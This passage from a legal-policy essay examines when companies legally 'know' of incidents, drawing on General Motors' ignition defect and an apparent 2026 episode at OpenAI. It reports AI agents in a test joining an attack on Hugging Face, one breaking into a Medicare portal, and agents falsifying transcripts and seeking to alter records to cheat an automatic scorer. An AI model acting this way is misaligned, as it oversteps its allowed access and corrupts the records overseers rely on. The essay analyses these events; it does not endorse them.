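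The label still determined who found out, because security teams have procedures for notifying victims, whereas researchers may save an interesting result for a later paper. If OpenAI officials understood what the agents had done and withheld the news because the timing was bad, they concealed it, whichever label they used.

### Whether a company knows what is in its unread logs

The outside investigators had too much material to read themselves. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked inside OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They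 had to give much of the reading to "often-unreliable" AI agents, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

OpenAI's wider review covers around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, and the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on it. The review includes tests from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By October, the company had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents.

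Legal writers disagree about whether to treat stored information like this as knowledge. Diamantis argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they knew information on their servers and intended the decisions of their automated systems. Otherwise, he warned, companies could escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. He adapted the philosophical theory that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if they rely on it to remember things.

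The notebook comparison suggests a limit to his argument. People consult their notebooks, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have consulted the record of the Medicare break-in until August. A monitoring system that alerts staff looks much more like part of a company's thinking than an archive does.

The opposing view is that knowledge requires a person. Solow's argument from the newspaper's files supports this view, and Judge Tatel's objection to pooling employees' knowledge would apply even more strongly to 50 petabytes of data that no employee has read. If unread data counted as knowledge, a company would "know" about events that it could not have uncovered in time with any reasonable effort.

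As in the Raine case, the company would also "know" the errors in its records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All of the falsification they saw was small-scale. But a log that an agent can alter is worse evidence than an old crash file, because the agent may have helped write the record of its own actions.

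Constructive knowledge seems a better fit, as it did for automated flags on users' messages. The question would then be what a careful developer would have read. OpenAI's own report contains evidence against the company on this point. OpenAI used an automatic review system in its commercial products but not in these tests. When staff later ran the system on some transcripts from the attack, they found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI had a reason to disable safeguards in the tests, since it wanted to measure everything the models could do, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to a program that only reads transcripts and alerts staff.

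There is little sign of deliberate ignorance. Nobody is known to have left the logs unread so they could deny knowledge later, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident by looking for problems. There would be more reason to suspect deliberate ignorance if a developer stopped looking after a few embarrassing discoveries.

### Whether an agent's own information counts

Unlike a log, an agent acts on its information. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. If a human employee had written the same thing, ordinary imputation rules might have attributed knowledge of the attack to OpenAI as of 11 July, nine days before any person there understood it.

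American agency law has traditionally treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, takes this view. On this view, an AI agent, like a moderation program, has no knowledge to impute to its user, but the user is still responsible for what the agent does.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. The exchange claimed that the program's owner must have known the price was a mistake. To assess that claim, the majority of Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known and believed. This approach works reasonably well for a program like this one, which always responds to the same input in the same way. It works badly for OpenAI's agents, because nobody wrote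 an instruction to enter a health portal, and a programmer's beliefs would show little about what happened that night.

Treating agents as employees would solve that problem, but courts generally don't impute to an employer what an employee learns while acting solely against the employer's interests. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test, and some of them researched ways to alter the records that OpenAI would rely on. A prosecutor could cite the case of the lobbyist who defrauded Sun-Diamond to argue that an agent may serve its employer and cheat it at the same time. But it is hard to say what an AI agent's interests are, or whether a model trained to get high scores has any interests apart from the task.

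For now, it is probably better to ignore what the agent "knew" and ask what people did about it. An agent's written reasoning can show that a danger was detectable by a particular date. Whether the company was careless then depends on whether anyone had arranged for someone to read that reasoning.

It is harder to establish when a company first knew of an incident if an AI reviews the logs. OpenAI uses its models to search the old logs, so a model may mark a record as a probable break-in days before a person opens it. The security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, but the company may have known earlier.

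### "Discovering", "learning" and "becoming aware"

New AI laws use different words for the event that starts a reporting deadline. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to show how its practices matched two "emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026): California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each requires the developer to report a particular kind of incident, so the first question is whether the Medicare break-in would count.

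The California law, known as SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. As enacted in 2025, it covers four kinds of event:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
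- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Medicare break-in fits none of these categories. It injured nobody, and the agent tricked a government website rather than OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to the last category, because agents tried to tamper with their transcripts during a test that OpenAI hadn't designed to elicit deception. But in a shorter summary of the METR findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue about whether they had deceived the developer.

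New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text that legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after "learning" of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Medicare agent went beyond what anyone had asked, but its unauthorized access to health statistics would probably not count as such evidence. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, making such a case less likely to qualify.

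The European code has the reporting category most likely to apply. According to The Next Web, a company that has signed the code, such as OpenAI, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of when it "becomes aware" of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. An agent breaking into a government system is certainly a cybersecurity breach, but Australian officials rated the impact of the breach as low, and a European regulator might doubt that it was serious or that an event in Australia was the regulator's concern.

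Suppose that the incident did qualify everywhere. The deadlines would be as follows.

| Rule | Trigger and time limit | Likelihood that Medicare qualifies | Deadline counting from 12 August | Deadline if logs count from 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering", 15 days | Very low | 27 August | 3 July |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | "Learning", 72 hours | Low | 15 August | 21 June |
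| EU code | "Becomes aware", 5 days | Uncertain | 17 August | 23 June |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all of these deadlines, California's by two weeks. The verb in each rule matters less than the number of days allowed. All three verbs most naturally describe a person finding something out, and none clearly covers what a developer should have found out. The New York wording is a little stricter, because a developer with grounds for a reasonable belief couldn't wait for certainty. Kwon's explanation that OpenAI wanted more facts would have been a weak excuse under that wording.

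If the verbs require a person to know, the eight weeks when the Medicare record sat unread don't count toward the time limit, and a developer that never reviews its logs would never be late. If unread logs count, OpenAI could have met any of the deadlines only if someone had read the right transcript, out of billions, in time. A court would probably choose the first reading, because under the second even a diligent company would break the law. General Motors' five-day duty had a similar weakness, because it began only when the company made a formal decision.

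Services Australia would not have received a warning under any of these rules. The reports go to officials in California, New York and Europe, and The Next Web notes that the European reports are not public. The agency's portal could have stayed vulnerable even if OpenAI had met every deadline.

OpenAI has tried to fill part of this gap voluntarily. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which any employee can flag an incident to its safety and alignment teams. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

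This sets the slowest reporting schedule for the people who might most need prompt reports. The Medicare incident would presumably have gone on the slow track, and on 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff was already wondering which category it fell into. The time limits also seem to depend on how the company classifies a case, so a dispute over the classification could take weeks.

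Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. That promise fixes the problem better than the published timetable does, provided staff take "immediately" to mean before they finish investigating. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A law with a reporting deadline that ran from when someone read the log would have addressed the last 29 days of the Medicare delay, but not the first eight weeks.

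## Proposals for making companies find out what their employees know

A company that checks its own operations can prevent crimes, but it also creates evidence of what it knew. Diamantis argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that American law handles this conflict badly. Under respondeat superior, prosecutors usually have to find one employee who knew everything the crime requires, so a company is legally safer if the facts stay scattered among its employees. In any large company, facts end up scattered without anyone intending it, unless somebody pays to collect them.

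Diamantis imagines a pipeline company whose lawyers know the safety rules and whose field staff know how the pipeline actually runs. The two groups talked until an executive worried about criminal liability interfered. Diamantis thinks her interference is morally equivalent to knowing about the violations. But wilful blindness probably doesn't cover it, because she kept other people ignorant rather than herself. Solow's proposal for charging companies over deliberate compartmentalization would cover it.

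The collective knowledge doctrine removes the reward for scattering facts among employees, but Diamantis thinks it pushes companies to collect too much. Taken literally, the doctrine achieves little. Suppose one teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a teller at another branch knows that the same customer withdrew another $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. The doctrine attributes all three facts to the bank, but not the conclusion that it must report the withdrawals. According to Diamantis, judges in practice attribute the conclusion to the company too, and the doctrine doesn't limit how many conclusions they can attribute. To be safe, a company would have to gather everything its employees know and work out everything that follows from it.

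No company can do that, and he thinks trying would be wasteful. After some point, another dollar spent on compliance prevents less than a dollar of harm. He notes that JPMorgan alone had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents. The comparison shows that compliance is expensive, but not that the money is wasted, because it leaves out how much crime the officers prevent.

### Counting only cheap and obvious conclusions

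In his 2016 article, Diamantis suggested that jurors infer a company's state of mind from its acts and circumstances, as they do with a person. Under his later, more specific "functional" test, a company knows whatever any employee knows through the job, plus any conclusion from those facts that isn't too distant. The distance depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would cost this company to build and run a system that gathers the facts so that an employee could draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the proportion of similar companies that already have such a system.

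He sets both thresholds high so that the test doesn't treat carelessness as knowledge. The conclusion must take relatively little effort to reach, and a large majority of comparable companies must have been in a position to reach it. A reasonableness test would hold a company only to what an average company would have found out.

In 2012, General Motors connected the key to the airbags with little apparent effort, using scales made for weighing fish and a search of its files. The test, however, counts the cost of a system that would have brought those two facts together before anyone knew they mattered. A rule requiring crash investigators to ask engineers why a key was in the wrong position would probably have been cheap, but a database of everything the engineers knew would not. The result could depend on which system the court has in mind. Prosecutors would also need evidence of how other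 large carmakers handled such crash records.

This reliance on other companies is a weakness, because if a whole industry neglects its crash records, no conclusion from them counts as obvious, and each company's neglect protects the others. Diamantis replies that governments can raise industry practice through regulation, civil liability, tax incentives and settlements with individual companies, and that the test would then become stricter automatically. That would take time, and it would help least in a new industry. If most AI developers don't read their agents' transcripts, a court might decide that nothing in the transcripts was obvious.

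A standard based on effort may eventually count against those developers. Diamantis expected automation and AI to make compliance cheaper, which would expand what companies are considered to know. But the cost of METR's investigation suggests that reading transcripts on a large scale still takes effort.

He concedes that courts would need expert witnesses and that companies would find it harder to predict the outcome of a case, but he thinks better incentives would justify both drawbacks. He seems right about the experts, since courts already use them in complicated cases. Unpredictability is a more serious problem in criminal law, because people should be able to tell in advance what is a crime.

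### Reading a company's purpose from its systems

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant looks for a company's state of mind in the way it operates. People use recipes, maps and notes to help them remember and make decisions. A company has no memory of its own, so it needs systems to keep its staff acting consistently as individuals come and go. Bant argues that such systems exist to achieve something, so a court can learn what a company intends by examining how they work. She calls this "systems intentionality". In her view the system itself embodies the intention, so the court isn't inferring a hidden one.

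Her model covers formal policies, unwritten practices and fully automated processes. In an article for ANZSOG, a school of government serving Australia and New Zealand, she calls existing rules "hopelessly inapt where they are needed most", meaning in large companies, where knowledge is held in silos well below the board.

According to Bant, a royal commission on a casino operator in the Australian state of Victoria adopted her analysis in 2021. The High Court of Australia considered unconscionable conduct in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, cited her model and decided questions of corporate intention and knowledge consistently with it, according to her own note on the case. Edelman had refused in the *Kojic* case to combine what two bank officers knew. That refusal is compatible with her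 model, because a court can infer a bank's purpose from its procedures without combining what its employees know.

The main difficulty is that systems often have effects nobody wanted. General Motors' practice of settling crash claims one at a time helped keep engineers from learning about the key, but its apparent purpose was to close claims. *Corporate Evil*, which applies the model, answers that omissions and gaps built into a system "may be understood as a matter of choice". This answer is convincing when a company learns that a gap is hiding problems and keeps it anyway, or when someone removes a check that used to work, but less so when the gap comes from an old division of labour that nobody has thought about.

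Even a system that a company designed deliberately is better evidence of the company's general purpose than of its knowledge of a particular fact. A court might conclude from how General Motors handled claims that the company cared more about closing cases than about understanding crashes, but that evidence would hardly show that it knew a Cobalt's key could disable the airbags.

### Asking what a company's controls throw away

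Elliott's proposal in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* avoids the question of what a company intended. He draws on management cybernetics, the study of how large organizations regulate themselves, which the British academic Stafford Beer founded. Its practitioners treat a complicated system as a black box and study its inputs and outputs. Elliott quotes the economist Dan Davies, who thinks that attributing motives to a company means making assumptions about the inside of the box. This objection applies directly to Bant's model. She could reply that the law requires a state of mind for most serious offences, so courts cannot avoid such assumptions.

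In Beer's model, one part of an organization does the work and another regulates it. The regulating part can't handle every detail, so its designers have to throw some information away. A thermostat, for example, reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold", which is enough to control a heater. In an organization, managers deal only with the special cases. Elliott would have courts ask whether a company designed its controls to keep the kinds of information the law required it to act on.

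General Motors' recall process required staff to class each problem as a safety issue or not. Once they had classed stalling as an inconvenience, it dropped out of the process. OpenAI's moderation system seems to have scored Adam Raine's last photograph without using his earlier messages. In both cases, someone could have asked in advance what information the process would leave out.

The proposal works best when a law specifies what information a company must collect, as the bank reporting rules did. Fraud laws don't specify this, and Elliott accepts that the question is harder under them. He suggests considering the best practice of similar firms, how often the same kind of crime got past the company's controls, and how easily the company could have changed those controls. The first and third factors are close to Diamantis's obviousness and effort, so the two proposals might often produce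 the same verdict.

Under Elliott's approach, a court could convict a company for having poor controls without proof that anybody knew they were poor. He defends this by arguing that corporate criminal law exists to make companies prevent their own crimes, and that companies don't have minds in the way people do. This is a good argument for new offences based on how a company is run, like the British corporate manslaughter law, but a weaker one for convicting a company under an existing statute that requires it to have acted "knowingly".

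### What it costs to stay ignorant

An invented example shows how the choice of rule could change a company's behaviour. Suppose different employees of a carmaker hold facts that together reveal a defect. Putting the facts together would cost $2 million and repairing the defect would cost another $3 million, for a total of $5 million. If the company does not repair the defect and a court decides that it knew, the penalty is $10 million.

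| Rule | Chance of the penalty | Expected cost of staying ignorant | Cost of finding out and repairing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | 20%, if prosecutors can show that one employee knew everything | $2 million | $5 million | Stay ignorant |
| Collective knowledge | 100% | $10 million | $5 million | Find out |
| Test of the information system | 70%, if the court finds the system unreasonable | $7 million | $5 million | Find out |

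Finding out costs a company less than staying ignorant whenever the chance of the penalty is above 50 percent. The 70 percent figure assumes a reasonableness test, which is looser than Diamantis's. If his higher thresholds reduced the chance to 40 percent, staying ignorant would cost $4 million, less than finding out, so his test would also reward ignorance.

Under respondeat superior, cheaper information wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would be better off leaving the facts scattered even if joining them cost nothing. Once the facts were joined, some employee would know everything, and leaving the defect alone would cost the company $10 million. It would therefore make the repair for $3 million, which is more than the $2 million penalty it would expect if the facts stayed scattered.

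The results also depend on the assumption that prosecutors investigate every case. If they investigate only 40 percent, the expected cost of ignorance falls to $4 million under collective knowledge and $2.8 million under the test of the information system. Under all three rules, the company then saves money by staying ignorant.

The example assumes that the defect exists, which a real company wouldn't know before it compared its files. Suppose only one comparison in ten would reveal a defect. Each comparison would then cost an average of $2.3 million, including $300,000 for repairs, while staying ignorant would cost an average of $1 million even under collective knowledge, so the company wouldn't look. Under that rule, looking saves money only if the chance of finding a defect is above about 29 percent, so the rule doesn't always push companies to collect too much information.

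Diamantis's worry is justified when the penalty is much larger than the harm. Collective knowledge could then make the company spend $5 million to prevent only $4 million of damage, although the same spending would be well worth it to prevent $50 million of damage. The example gives no figure for the harm, so it shows which rules reward finding out but not which rule is best for society.

Ordinary lawsuits could matter more than any of these rules. Suppose the company also expected to pay injured customers $4 million regardless of what it knew, and the repair would prevent the injuries. Staying ignorant would then cost $6 million even under respondeat superior, more than finding out would. Strict product liability, one of the Raines' claims against OpenAI, has this effect because it doesn't require proof of knowledge.

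A test of the information system also gives companies a reason to make the system look better than it is. Suppose the carmaker could spend $1 million on manuals and training that reduced the chance of the penalty from 70 to 30 percent. Staying ignorant would then have an expected cost of $4 million, including that spending, and nobody would have put the facts together. Diamantis quotes a warning that some compliance programmes are "hollow facades". Elliott recommends that courts examine how staff actually use the procedures, which could reduce this problem.

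### What General Motors changed

General Motors appointed a vice president for vehicle safety in 2014, before it reached its deal with prosecutors. That year it also started Speak Up for Safety, a programme that encouraged employees to report possible hazards and recognized those who did.

Such reforms can make it harder for a company to stay ignorant. In the invented example, if employees' reports raised from 20 to 60 percent the chance that one person knew everything, staying ignorant would cost the company $6 million under respondeat superior, and it would do better to find out.

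A reporting programme works best when an employee already suspects a hazard. It would have given the engineer who thought in 2005 that the stalls could be dangerous another way to raise his concern, although his colleagues already knew his opinion and had overruled him. An employee who knew only that turning the key to Accessory cut power to the airbags had no obvious hazard to report. The general counsel's new review of cases involving death or serious injury is a better remedy for fragmented knowledge, because it can prompt someone to ask about an unexplained crash even when nobody suspects a defect.

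The 2015 agreement added an independent monitor for three years. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the monitor was to review General Motors' policies and practices on public statements about safety, the sharing of engineering data, and recalls. Sharing engineering data could help employees put together what each of them knew. The reviews of public statements and recalls dealt more with what the company had done after its staff understood the danger.

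There is little public evidence that any of this worked. The company's many ignition switch recalls in 2014 are weak evidence, because it was then under intense pressure from Congress and regulators, and the monitor had not yet started. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the agreement ended in 2018, which suggests that the company had kept to the terms but doesn't show whether warnings reached the right people sooner.

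The 2023 Cruise crash is mixed evidence on whether General Motors' reforms worked. They did not stop Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, from filing incomplete reports, but Cruise corrected the reports after General Motors pressured it.

Better evidence would include how many employee reports led to recalls and how long each recall took after the first report. The number of reports alone would be ambiguous, because an increase could mean more hazards or more trust in the programme. Average recall times can also mislead, as General Motors' 2012 figures probably did.

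### What AI developers have set up

Some AI developers have named an official to receive safety concerns. Anthropic's safety policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the company's compliance with it. Under the 2025 version, staff could report possible breaches to this officer anonymously, and the company promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Giving one person this responsibility could help prevent the kind of confusion Cruise had over who should inform the regulators. But the officer depends on what staff choose to report, and there is little public information about how often they report concerns or what happens to those reports.

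Rules for passing warnings upward help only when managers haven't already received the warning. OpenAI employees had debated the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account before the shooting, so a faster route to managers would probably have changed nothing. Before the Hugging Face attack, a rule could have required the responders who found the agents' message board to report it to leaders, even though the responders thought the test could continue. No published results show whether OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment works.

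California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an internal channel through which employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks can report concerns anonymously. The developer must give the employee monthly updates and generally share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Directors who receive such a report would find it hard to argue, as General Motors' directors could, that nobody had warned them.

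The channel is for employees who believe they have seen a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This makes it useful against concealment, when somebody understands the danger and wants it known. It does much less for fragmented knowledge, because an employee who has only one harmless-looking fact has no reason to use it.

Outsiders have sometimes been better than insiders at connecting facts, as the police officer and the university researchers were with the Cobalt. At OpenAI, the METR investigators quickly established much about how the agents had organized their attack. These successes don't show how often outside evaluators miss something. METR also arrived after the attack, and its agreement with OpenAI allowed it to study what the agents did, but not whether employees had passed on the earlier warnings.

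A company could test how well it connects what its employees know by giving two teams different halves of the information about an invented hazard and timing how long it takes anyone to put the halves together. Security departments already do something similar when they send employees fake phishing emails. No AI developer appears to have published the results of such a test.
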